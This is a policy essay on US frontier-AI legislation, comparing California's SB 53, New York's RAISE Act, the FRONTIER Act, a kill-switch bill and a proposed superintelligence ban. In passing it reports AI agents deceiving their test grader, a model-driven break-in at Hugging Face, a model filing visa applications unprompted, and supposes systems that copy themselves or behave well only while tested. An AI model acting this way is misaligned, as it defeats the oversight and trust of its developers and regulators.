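Officials know less about frontier models than the companies that build them, and supporters of reporting and audit laws think legislation should address that gap first. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which test would show that a model is safe enough to release. A legislature that wrote one into law now would probably choose badly, and would have to amend the statute whenever the models changed. But it can require developers to publish a plan for how they judge danger, follow it, and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. After a few years of such reports, officials should be better able to write technical standards.

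The White House Accord asks six companies for some of the same conduct, but a statute also covers companies that never signed and can be enforced in court. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-author of the main federal bill, saying that the bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". Her point about openness is a fair criticism of the June executive order and its classified test.

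The argument for starting with disclosure weakens each year, as experience makes it harder to claim that regulators know too little to do more. Amodei found it convincing in 2023 but no longer did by June 2026. Trahan says her bill should "just be the start".

### California

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to keep the ability to shut them down, and would have barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous in some uses. He then consulted a group of academics, who recommended transparency and outside verification. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted much of their advice on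 transparency, and Newsom signed it a year after the veto.

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies, tests for and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of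 catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

Every covered developer, whatever its size, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

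The state Attorney General enforces these requirements, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter one. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish or report, for making false statements, and for failing to follow its own framework. The last ground lets the state hold a company to promises it chose itself, but it also gives the company a reason to make vague ones.

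SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, but it might still have qualified under a separate category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive their grader, but lawyers could dispute whether a grader is a control and how much the risk had increased.

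### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's law, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and requires large developers to publish similar safety plans. They have only 72 hours to report an incident. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, whereas California sends its reports to an agency that mostly handles fires, floods and earthquakes. New York's office may be more useful than the higher fines, because someone has to read the filings and notice when one makes no sense.

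Under both laws, officials depend heavily on what a company reports about itself. Illinois's SB 315 addresses that problem by requiring developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Illinois legislature passed the bill only weeks before the first draft of a federal law appeared.

Mandatory audits need competent auditors, but no independent private market for them exists yet, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. The advocacy group concludes that the government should do the checking itself at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. California is trying to build the profession by statute. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which deals with independent evaluation, and AB 1405, which deals with standards for AI auditors.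 Both are meant to make audits credible before other laws rely on them, and neither does much to enforce safety directly.

It is still unclear what such an auditor would measure. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, raised this at a panel in Washington on December 1. He suggested borrowing from established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). An auditor can check today whether a company ran the tests it promised. Judging whether those were the right tests is much harder, and legislators wanted to put that question off by starting with disclosure.

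### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a 269-page discussion draft. LawAI, a think tank, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework but advised Congress not to pass it in that form, because it displaced too much state law and gave federal officials too little authority. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills and put the rules for the most capable models in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which they introduced on July 23.

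The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an independent auditor every year; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
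| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Retain a licensed outside body to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

The spending test is an improvement on the state laws. A laboratory can spend billions on a dangerous model before it has much to sell, and under a $500 million revenue test it would avoid the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act covers most such companies. But a developer must meet both the spending test and a revenue test to count as large, so a company that spends $5 billion and earns nothing would still avoid those duties, though it would have to report incidents.

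An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days, which reduces the incentive to promise as little as possible. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, which seems a mistake for compute at least. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. Congress would then have to amend the law, causing the delay that the approach is supposed to avoid.

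The bill's incident reporting rules are broader than California's. They cover loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights, even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four kinds of incident require no harm, and that the June draft had allowed 15 days for a report. OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside these terms, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. The deadline speeds up reporting but not discovery, so it would not have helped anyone notice sooner that Anthropic's model was filing visa applications.

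The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. An annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. For a very large developer, an "independent verification organisation" also assesses whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary licenses these verifiers, which must show that they are independent of the AI industry. They report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate the wording of a final draft before officials see it.

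The developer still picks its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the December panel that his colleagues are struggling with the same conflict of interest. To discourage leniency, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved prove inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Verifiers would otherwise have little to fear, because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

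The standard for acceptable safeguards is loose. Under the definition in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A company that sincerely expects its model to cure diseases and add trillions of dollars to the economy could use this definition to justify a great deal of risk. The definition leaves nearly all the technical judgement to the verifier, which fits the argument against writing standards too early, but two honest verifiers could disagree completely about the same model.

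The timetable is slow for people who worry about the next twelve months. Once the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on the work, a very large developer has up to a year before verification becomes compulsory. With the 180 days for writing the licensing rules, compulsory verification might start a year and a half after the law passes, and it won't start if no qualified firm applies.

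### What an official can do with a report

A common objection is that reports change nothing, and thezvi raised a version of it against Amodei's first principle. Even an accurate report protects nobody if the official who receives it can't act on it.

Under the state laws, an attorney general can sue to punish a developer that fails to disclose what the laws require, makes false statements or breaks its promises. Legislators, journalists and people who later sue for damages can also use the filings. But if a large developer truthfully reported that its new model was dangerous, and its framework still permitted releasing it, SB 53 would not give California the power to block the release.

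The federal bill goes further. Each day a violation continues counts as a new violation, so the $1 million maximum could grow to $365 million in a year. The US Attorney General could also seek an injunction, a court order to comply. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to deploy a model or use it internally. If a company's framework ruled out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, a court could order the company to follow that rule. Although the bill is written as a reporting and audit law, it would then enforce a limit on release that the company had set for itself.

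The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, such as after an incident, and this power would have been useful in July.

The bill is surprisingly weak on what happens after a verifier finds a serious deficiency. The verifier recommends corrections, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them, and the verifier then gives its opinion of the response. The bill does not clearly require the company to make the corrections, so a developer could respond on time, disagree with its verifier and continue as before. The disagreement would still be on record, and the main findings would be published. That gives companies some reason to comply, since they might have to defend their decision to a jury after an accident.

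The bill requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This registration requirement resembles a licence but doesn't give officials control over the models. The statement lists names, addresses and owners, and the bill gives officials no ground for refusing one because the model is dangerous.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This covers the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened. The power would also extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger left no time for it. A final order would require a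 written finding of fact and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting requirements support the emergency power in section 8, so the Act is more than a transparency law. Without incident reports or verifiers' assessments, the Secretary would struggle to write a finding that survived in court. A verifier that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

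Companies get some protection in return. A developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and has to show adequate evidence. If both sides take the full time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But no court may lift a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds, so a Secretary who wanted to hurt a company for political reasons could keep its best model off the market for several weeks before a judge considered the merits. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which gives an administration that likes to rely on its existing powers a reason to dislike that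 clause.

The power is strong but can be used only in narrow circumstances. The risk must be present or impending, and it must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. A heading in *Congress moves at tech pace* sums up the result as "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events". The July break-in did minimal damage, so to stop the training that led to it, a Secretary would have had to find that something far worse was close. A botnet within six to twelve months, as Amodei forecast, may not have been close enough. The power would be no use for pacing, since steady growth in capabilities is not an incident.

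Anthropic has circulated a more cautious version. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report of October 16, describes a draft with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act alone. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is also weaker than the outline Amodei published six weeks later, which would let regulators act before a risk was imminent.

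Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, who are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, released the outline of a SAFE AI Act in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record. It too combines reporting with a power to order corrections or an emergency stop. An order to correct a fault would be valuable, because it would give officials something to do about a problem that is too serious for a fine and too small for a shutdown. An outline leaves open the details that decide how such a power works, such as what an official has to prove and how soon a court can intervene. (Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act is a different proposal, for a testing process led by NIST.)

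### Whether a federal law should replace the state laws

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preempt the state laws. Section 9 forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the section targets. The Act would probably also preempt California's new law on independent evaluation as far as that law concerns catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that don't single out developers.

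The June draft would have displaced state laws on how companies build models, but only for three years. Section 9 of the bill covers fewer subjects and has no expiry date. Roll Call and other outlets still wrongly report that the bill has the three-year limit.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue for uniform standards. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, contrasts them with "a fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. State attorneys general would keep a role under the bill. Those who opted in would receive the federal reports and could sue for the federal penalties, but their cases would have to wait whenever the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

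Industry groups say that differing state rules are very expensive. CCIA's chief economist estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about rules that reach only a handful of companies. Schruers' warning at the December panel that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses has the same limit, because no small business trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. The few companies that do may find it a nuisance to send similar reports to four offices, but they can afford it.

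A better argument for one federal rule is that only the federal government can stop a model throughout the country, and that a single well-staffed office would read the reports more carefully than several small ones. But Congress could create that office without abolishing the state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, offered a reasonable test for the June draft, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), when he said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

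Trahan has since adopted a similar position. On November 19 her office published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The SAFE AI outline would likewise keep stronger state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that Trahan's new version would widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Those audits come closer to pacing than anything else in current reporting proposals, because the government would learn from them how much of the work of building new models AI is doing. The revised bill would still not slow that work down. Her office had not released the full text by the end of November.

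A floor is easy to apply when two laws differ in only one way. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, for example, is plainly stricter than California's 15 days. It is harder to say which law is more protective when one has a shorter deadline and the other defines incidents more broadly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and foreign rules, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope look small but have often held up legislation. If Congress doesn't name someone to decide such cases, the companies and the states will settle them in court, which may take years.

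### Congress after the November election

The House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action by early September. Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

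The new Congress will be friendlier to reporting and audit laws. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their choice. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will take a seat in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that he wants independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

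A bill would still have to get past President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" power over the companies. If he vetoes a bill and every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even a bill that Trump is willing to sign would need some Republican votes in the Senate, because Democrats are four short of the 60 that most bills need to get past a filibuster.

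This is why the change to floor preemption is risky. Removing most of the preemption should win over some Democrats and safety advocates who disliked the bill because of it, but preemption was also the main thing the bill offered Republicans and industry. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. She could then get a stronger bill through the House but lose the Republicans needed to override a veto. Keeping the old section 9 might hold the coalition together, but it would sacrifice three existing state laws. That seems unwise unless the federal law is clearly stronger than all three and has the staff to enforce it.

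Some Republican support doesn't depend on preemption. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose three chairs include a Texas Republican. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the September conference that disclosure and outside auditing already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates. In November, members of both parties were also trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The sponsors of a reporting law could try to attach it to that bill too.

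From January, the new majorities' Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena companies without Trump's signature. Lau and colleagues list AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects that Democrats mean to investigate. A subpoena can produce documents that a company would never publish, but it covers only what a committee thinks to ask for, whereas a reporting law requires the company to disclose information without being asked.

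At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did not expect one. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

States will probably act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more state governments. Some Republicans are interested too, although the administration has fought state AI laws for a year. In Utah, a bill by the Republican legislator Fiefia, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without a dissenting vote in 2026, then failed in the state Senate after the White House told the majority leader in a letter that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI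 Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one, and he plans to reintroduce the bill next session.

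## The case for licensing, and for a ban

Reporting laws and liability both depend on people learning from accidents. A company reports what went wrong, its victims sue, and other companies take more care. Supporters of licensing object that the first serious AI accident may be too big to learn from. They want a public authority to approve a frontier model before its developer releases it, and some want approval before training begins.

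### Harms that nobody can undo

Once a model's weights have been published or stolen, a government can't recall them, because it has no way to find every copy. A virus designed with a model's help would keep spreading after the developer had switched the model off. If agents copied themselves onto other people's computers, ordering the developer to shut them down might achieve nothing.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. A death while waiting for a treatment is as permanent as a death in an accident, so irreversibility alone can't settle the matter.

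A review is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of delaying the model. That expected loss is the chance that an unreviewed model causes a catastrophe, multiplied by the share of dangerous models a review would catch and by the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay costs $5 billion, and the review catches half of the dangerous models. The review is then worthwhile if more than one model in a hundred would otherwise cause a catastrophe. If it catches only a tenth of the dangerous models, the threshold rises to one in twenty.

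Nobody knows *p*, and informed people's estimates of it differ by far more than a factor of five. People who think AI could end human civilisation put *L* so high that even a tiny *p* justifies a long wait. But the calculation also shows that a licence is only as good as its tests, which is a problem for AI because testing is new to the field.

The case for approval before training rests on the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

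### How a licence would work

No US law licenses frontier models. A system for doing so would need roughly the steps that licensing authorities use in other industries:

1. Trigger. The law defines which models need approval. If approval must come before training, the trigger has to be something the developer knows in advance, such as the amount of computation it plans to use.
2. Application. The developer submits its safety plan, its security arrangements and any test results. It has to make the case for approval, whereas under a power to block, the government has to make the case against.
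3. Test. The authority, or a laboratory that it approves, examines the model. Testers should also see a version without the usual safeguards, since a thief could remove them.
4. Decision. The authority approves the model, refuses it or asks for more evidence. The law should set a deadline and specify whether the developer may go ahead if officials miss it.
5. Conditions. The authority may approve a model on terms, for instance that the developer monitors its use or doesn't publish the weights.
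6. Appeal. A company can ask a court to overturn a refusal. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a similar safeguard for a power to block releases, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports from a Reuters story. They had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.
7. Revocation. The authority withdraws approval if the developer breaks the conditions or new dangers appear. That works for a model on the developer's own servers, but it can't bring back published weights.

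A legislature also has to decide what to license. It can license the developer, as banking law licenses banks. Officials would review the company's security, staff and record, and one approval could cover many models, so this kind of licence is the cheapest to run. But a competent company can still build a dangerous model, and OpenAI would very likely have held such a licence in July.

Licensing each training run would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened, but officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to judge the plan, the security of the computers and the behaviour of earlier models, then guess what the new model will be able to do, which developers themselves often get wrong. A sensible law would probably approve each run in stages and require tests along the way.

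Requiring a licence for release lets officials examine a finished model, and China already makes companies file public chatbots with the authorities before launch. But a release licence does little about recursive self-improvement, because the developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Amodei used aviation as his model when he asked in June for a power to block AI releases. The Federal Aviation Administration has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly passengers in it. Certifying Boeing's 737 MAX took about five years from application to approval, even though it was only a new version of an old aircraft. The agency left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed within two years of entering service, partly because of a flight-control system that was not properly examined during certification.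 An AI regulator without its own experts would risk similar failures.

A five-year review is tolerable for a certified aircraft design, which stays in production for decades, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year. Reviewers would need to finish in weeks or a few months, or they would in effect be banning each generation of models.

Drug approval is faster at the final stage. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it for review. The agency can also block the first human trial, attach conditions to an approval, or withdraw it. Drug law therefore controls both research and sale, much as a combined AI licence would control both training and release.

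Unlike a drug, a general-purpose AI model has no defined use. A company seeks approval for a drug to treat a particular disease, and trials measure whether patients with that disease get better. People use a model for law, chemistry, programming and much else, and nobody can run a trial for each use. Regulators could limit testing to a few dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a pass would mean only that the model had shown none of them in the tests.

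Nuclear licensing is the best comparison for the irreversibility argument because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects an applicant to show in advance that its reactor will withstand serious accidents. NuScale, an American designer of small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million preparing its application for design certification. The leading AI companies could afford that sum, but hardly anyone trying to catch up with them could.

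An AI licence would have to require developers to guard a model's weights against theft from the first day of training, as nuclear law does for bomb-grade fuel. Inspectors can visit a reactor for the rest of its life because it stays where it was built, but a model's weights fit on a few storage drives, and officials can't inspect copies they don't know about.

### What Altman and Amodei told the Senate in 2023

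Both chief executives have asked for similar measures before. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. He also asked for independent experts to audit the models and for rules that would spare small companies.

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee in July 2023. He warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He recommended requiring powerful new models to pass safety tests, including tests by outside groups and national security experts, before the public could use them. He admitted that the science of testing AI was in its infancy and asked Congress to fund it.

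By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead in AI. OpenAI's June 2026 plan partly returns to his earlier position by accepting compulsory testing, but it still leaves the decision to release to the company.

In 2023 Amodei testified that AI models should have to pass tests for dangers such as biological weapons. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to greatly narrow the parts of SB 1047 that let the state act before any harm had happened, and for the next two years it mostly backed transparency laws. In June 2026 Amodei again asked for tests with consequences. His explanation, that a detailed law in 2023 would have missed the real risks, is reasonable, but it fits poorly with his testimony that year, which had already named biological weapons.

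The two changes suggest that legislators shouldn't design a law around what the companies will accept in a given year. They don't prove bad faith, since the technology and the politics both changed a lot.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, led the subcommittee that heard both men, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. In September 2023 the two senators published a framework that called for an independent body to license developers of the most advanced models, but the bill they introduced two years later is milder.

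The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories have long done secret work on nuclear weapons. Developers would have to take part and give the Secretary whatever is needed to run the programme, which could include the code, training data and weights. Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting those duties, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

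The tests would be classified and would include attempts to break the model's safeguards with methods at least as good as those real attackers are likely to use. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks and the safety measures.

The bill sets no pass mark. A developer that took part in testing, handed over its data and received an alarming report could still release the model, so the bill makes testing compulsory but does not create a licence. It also sets no time limit for a test. A Secretary who wanted to delay a release might argue that the developer had not finished taking part, and a court would have to decide what "participate" means.

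Licensing might come later, because within 360 days the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, with recommendations on certification and licensing. The Secretary would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Officials would spend a year running tests before they proposed a standard, which answers the complaint that nobody knows which tests to require.

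The bill has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since it was introduced on September 29, 2025. After the summer's break-ins, the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican leaders had other priorities, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation.

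Two weeks later Hawley announced a different bill. It would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly, and expose them to criminal charges if they know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him comparing AI to any other product. A recklessness rule could cover a case like Hugging Face, where nobody intended the attack, but only after the harm was done.

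### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The bill would amend the law that created the Department of Homeland Security.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or completely shut down a system. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of those steps for a system capable of catastrophic harm. The response is meant to match the severity of the incident. Developers would also report incidents and keep the records investigators need.

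The bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue whose models meet a compute test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* puts the penalty for defying an emergency shutdown order at up to $20 million a day, while Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the same sum per violation. Both could be right if each day of defiance counts as a new violation.

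This is an emergency power that would not require approval before training or release. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, defends it by saying that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He argues that customers will trust a system more if its maker can stop it. His argument is good for agents running on a company's own servers. But the switch would not stop copies run from stolen weights, and it would help only if someone noticed the problem in time.

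The sponsors present the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, but Tom's Hardware describes the shutdown power as applying to deployed models. A shutdown order could have covered OpenAI's agents only if the law treated internal testing as deployment. The duty to keep a working off switch may be more useful in this case than the power to order a shutdown, because OpenAI had strong reasons to stop the agents itself once it knew what they were doing.

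### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Licensing requires a good enough test, and supporters of a ban doubt that human examiners could ever test a system much cleverer than themselves. Such a system might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. They conclude that no regulator could safely license superintelligence.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily pause other advanced AI, and create a licensing system to follow the pause.

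Sen. Bernie Sanders' bill defines artificial superintelligence as either a system that exceeds people's mental abilities across most domains, or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip people of their power, and then do it (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier summary from his office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader. It covered systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that existing models already fitted that wording.

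The new wording is better, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a domain and when a model has passed the halfway mark. The second definition has a more serious problem, because the surest proof that a system can disempower humanity is that it has done so, and officials who act before then have to rely on a forecast.

The sponsors deal with this by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several of these, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Banning systems that show such warning signs is a sensible way to stop short of the danger. But OpenAI's agents have already tried to deceive the grader of their tests, and today's models can mislead people in simpler ways, so a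 broad reading of the clause could outlaw much of what companies sell now. The law would need a measurable standard for each characteristic, and a licensing authority would face the same scientific problem.

The pause would start as soon as the bill became law and would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The bill would therefore cover systems well below the 2026 frontier.

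According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system during the pause, or deploying one that was not already on the market. Fine-tuning, which is further training to change how a finished model behaves, is one of the main ways to repair a fault. Unless the law exempts repairs, a company that found a dangerous flaw in a released model might have to withdraw the model rather than fix it. Much safety research also involves training large models. Amodei wants a slower pace so that researchers can do that work, but this pause would halt a good part of it.

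The pause has no set end date and would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. This condition gives companies a strong motive to help the department get started, and it gives great influence to whoever controls appointments and budgets. The Senate could prolong the pause for years by refusing to confirm a secretary, while a secretary who disliked regulation could end it quickly by issuing weak rules.

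After the pause, the department would license developers, training runs and releases. A company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. Roll Call reports that the company would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Officials could order a dangerous system taken off the internet, changed or disabled, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide.

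Company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other people could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation, their intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Sanders's office calls this the "corporate death penalty" and compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The threat to individuals matters because a company that expects to earn trillions of dollars from superintelligence might treat almost any fine as a business expense.

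Some employees of the leading laboratories support the bill. One is Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Associated Press, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Their support shows that some people inside the laboratories share the fear, but not how many. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the Kill Switch Act, gave the sponsors credit but asked for "a more measured approach".

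Many opponents ask what happens if the United States stops and China doesn't. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek such an agreement. Sanders cites as a precedent the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist.

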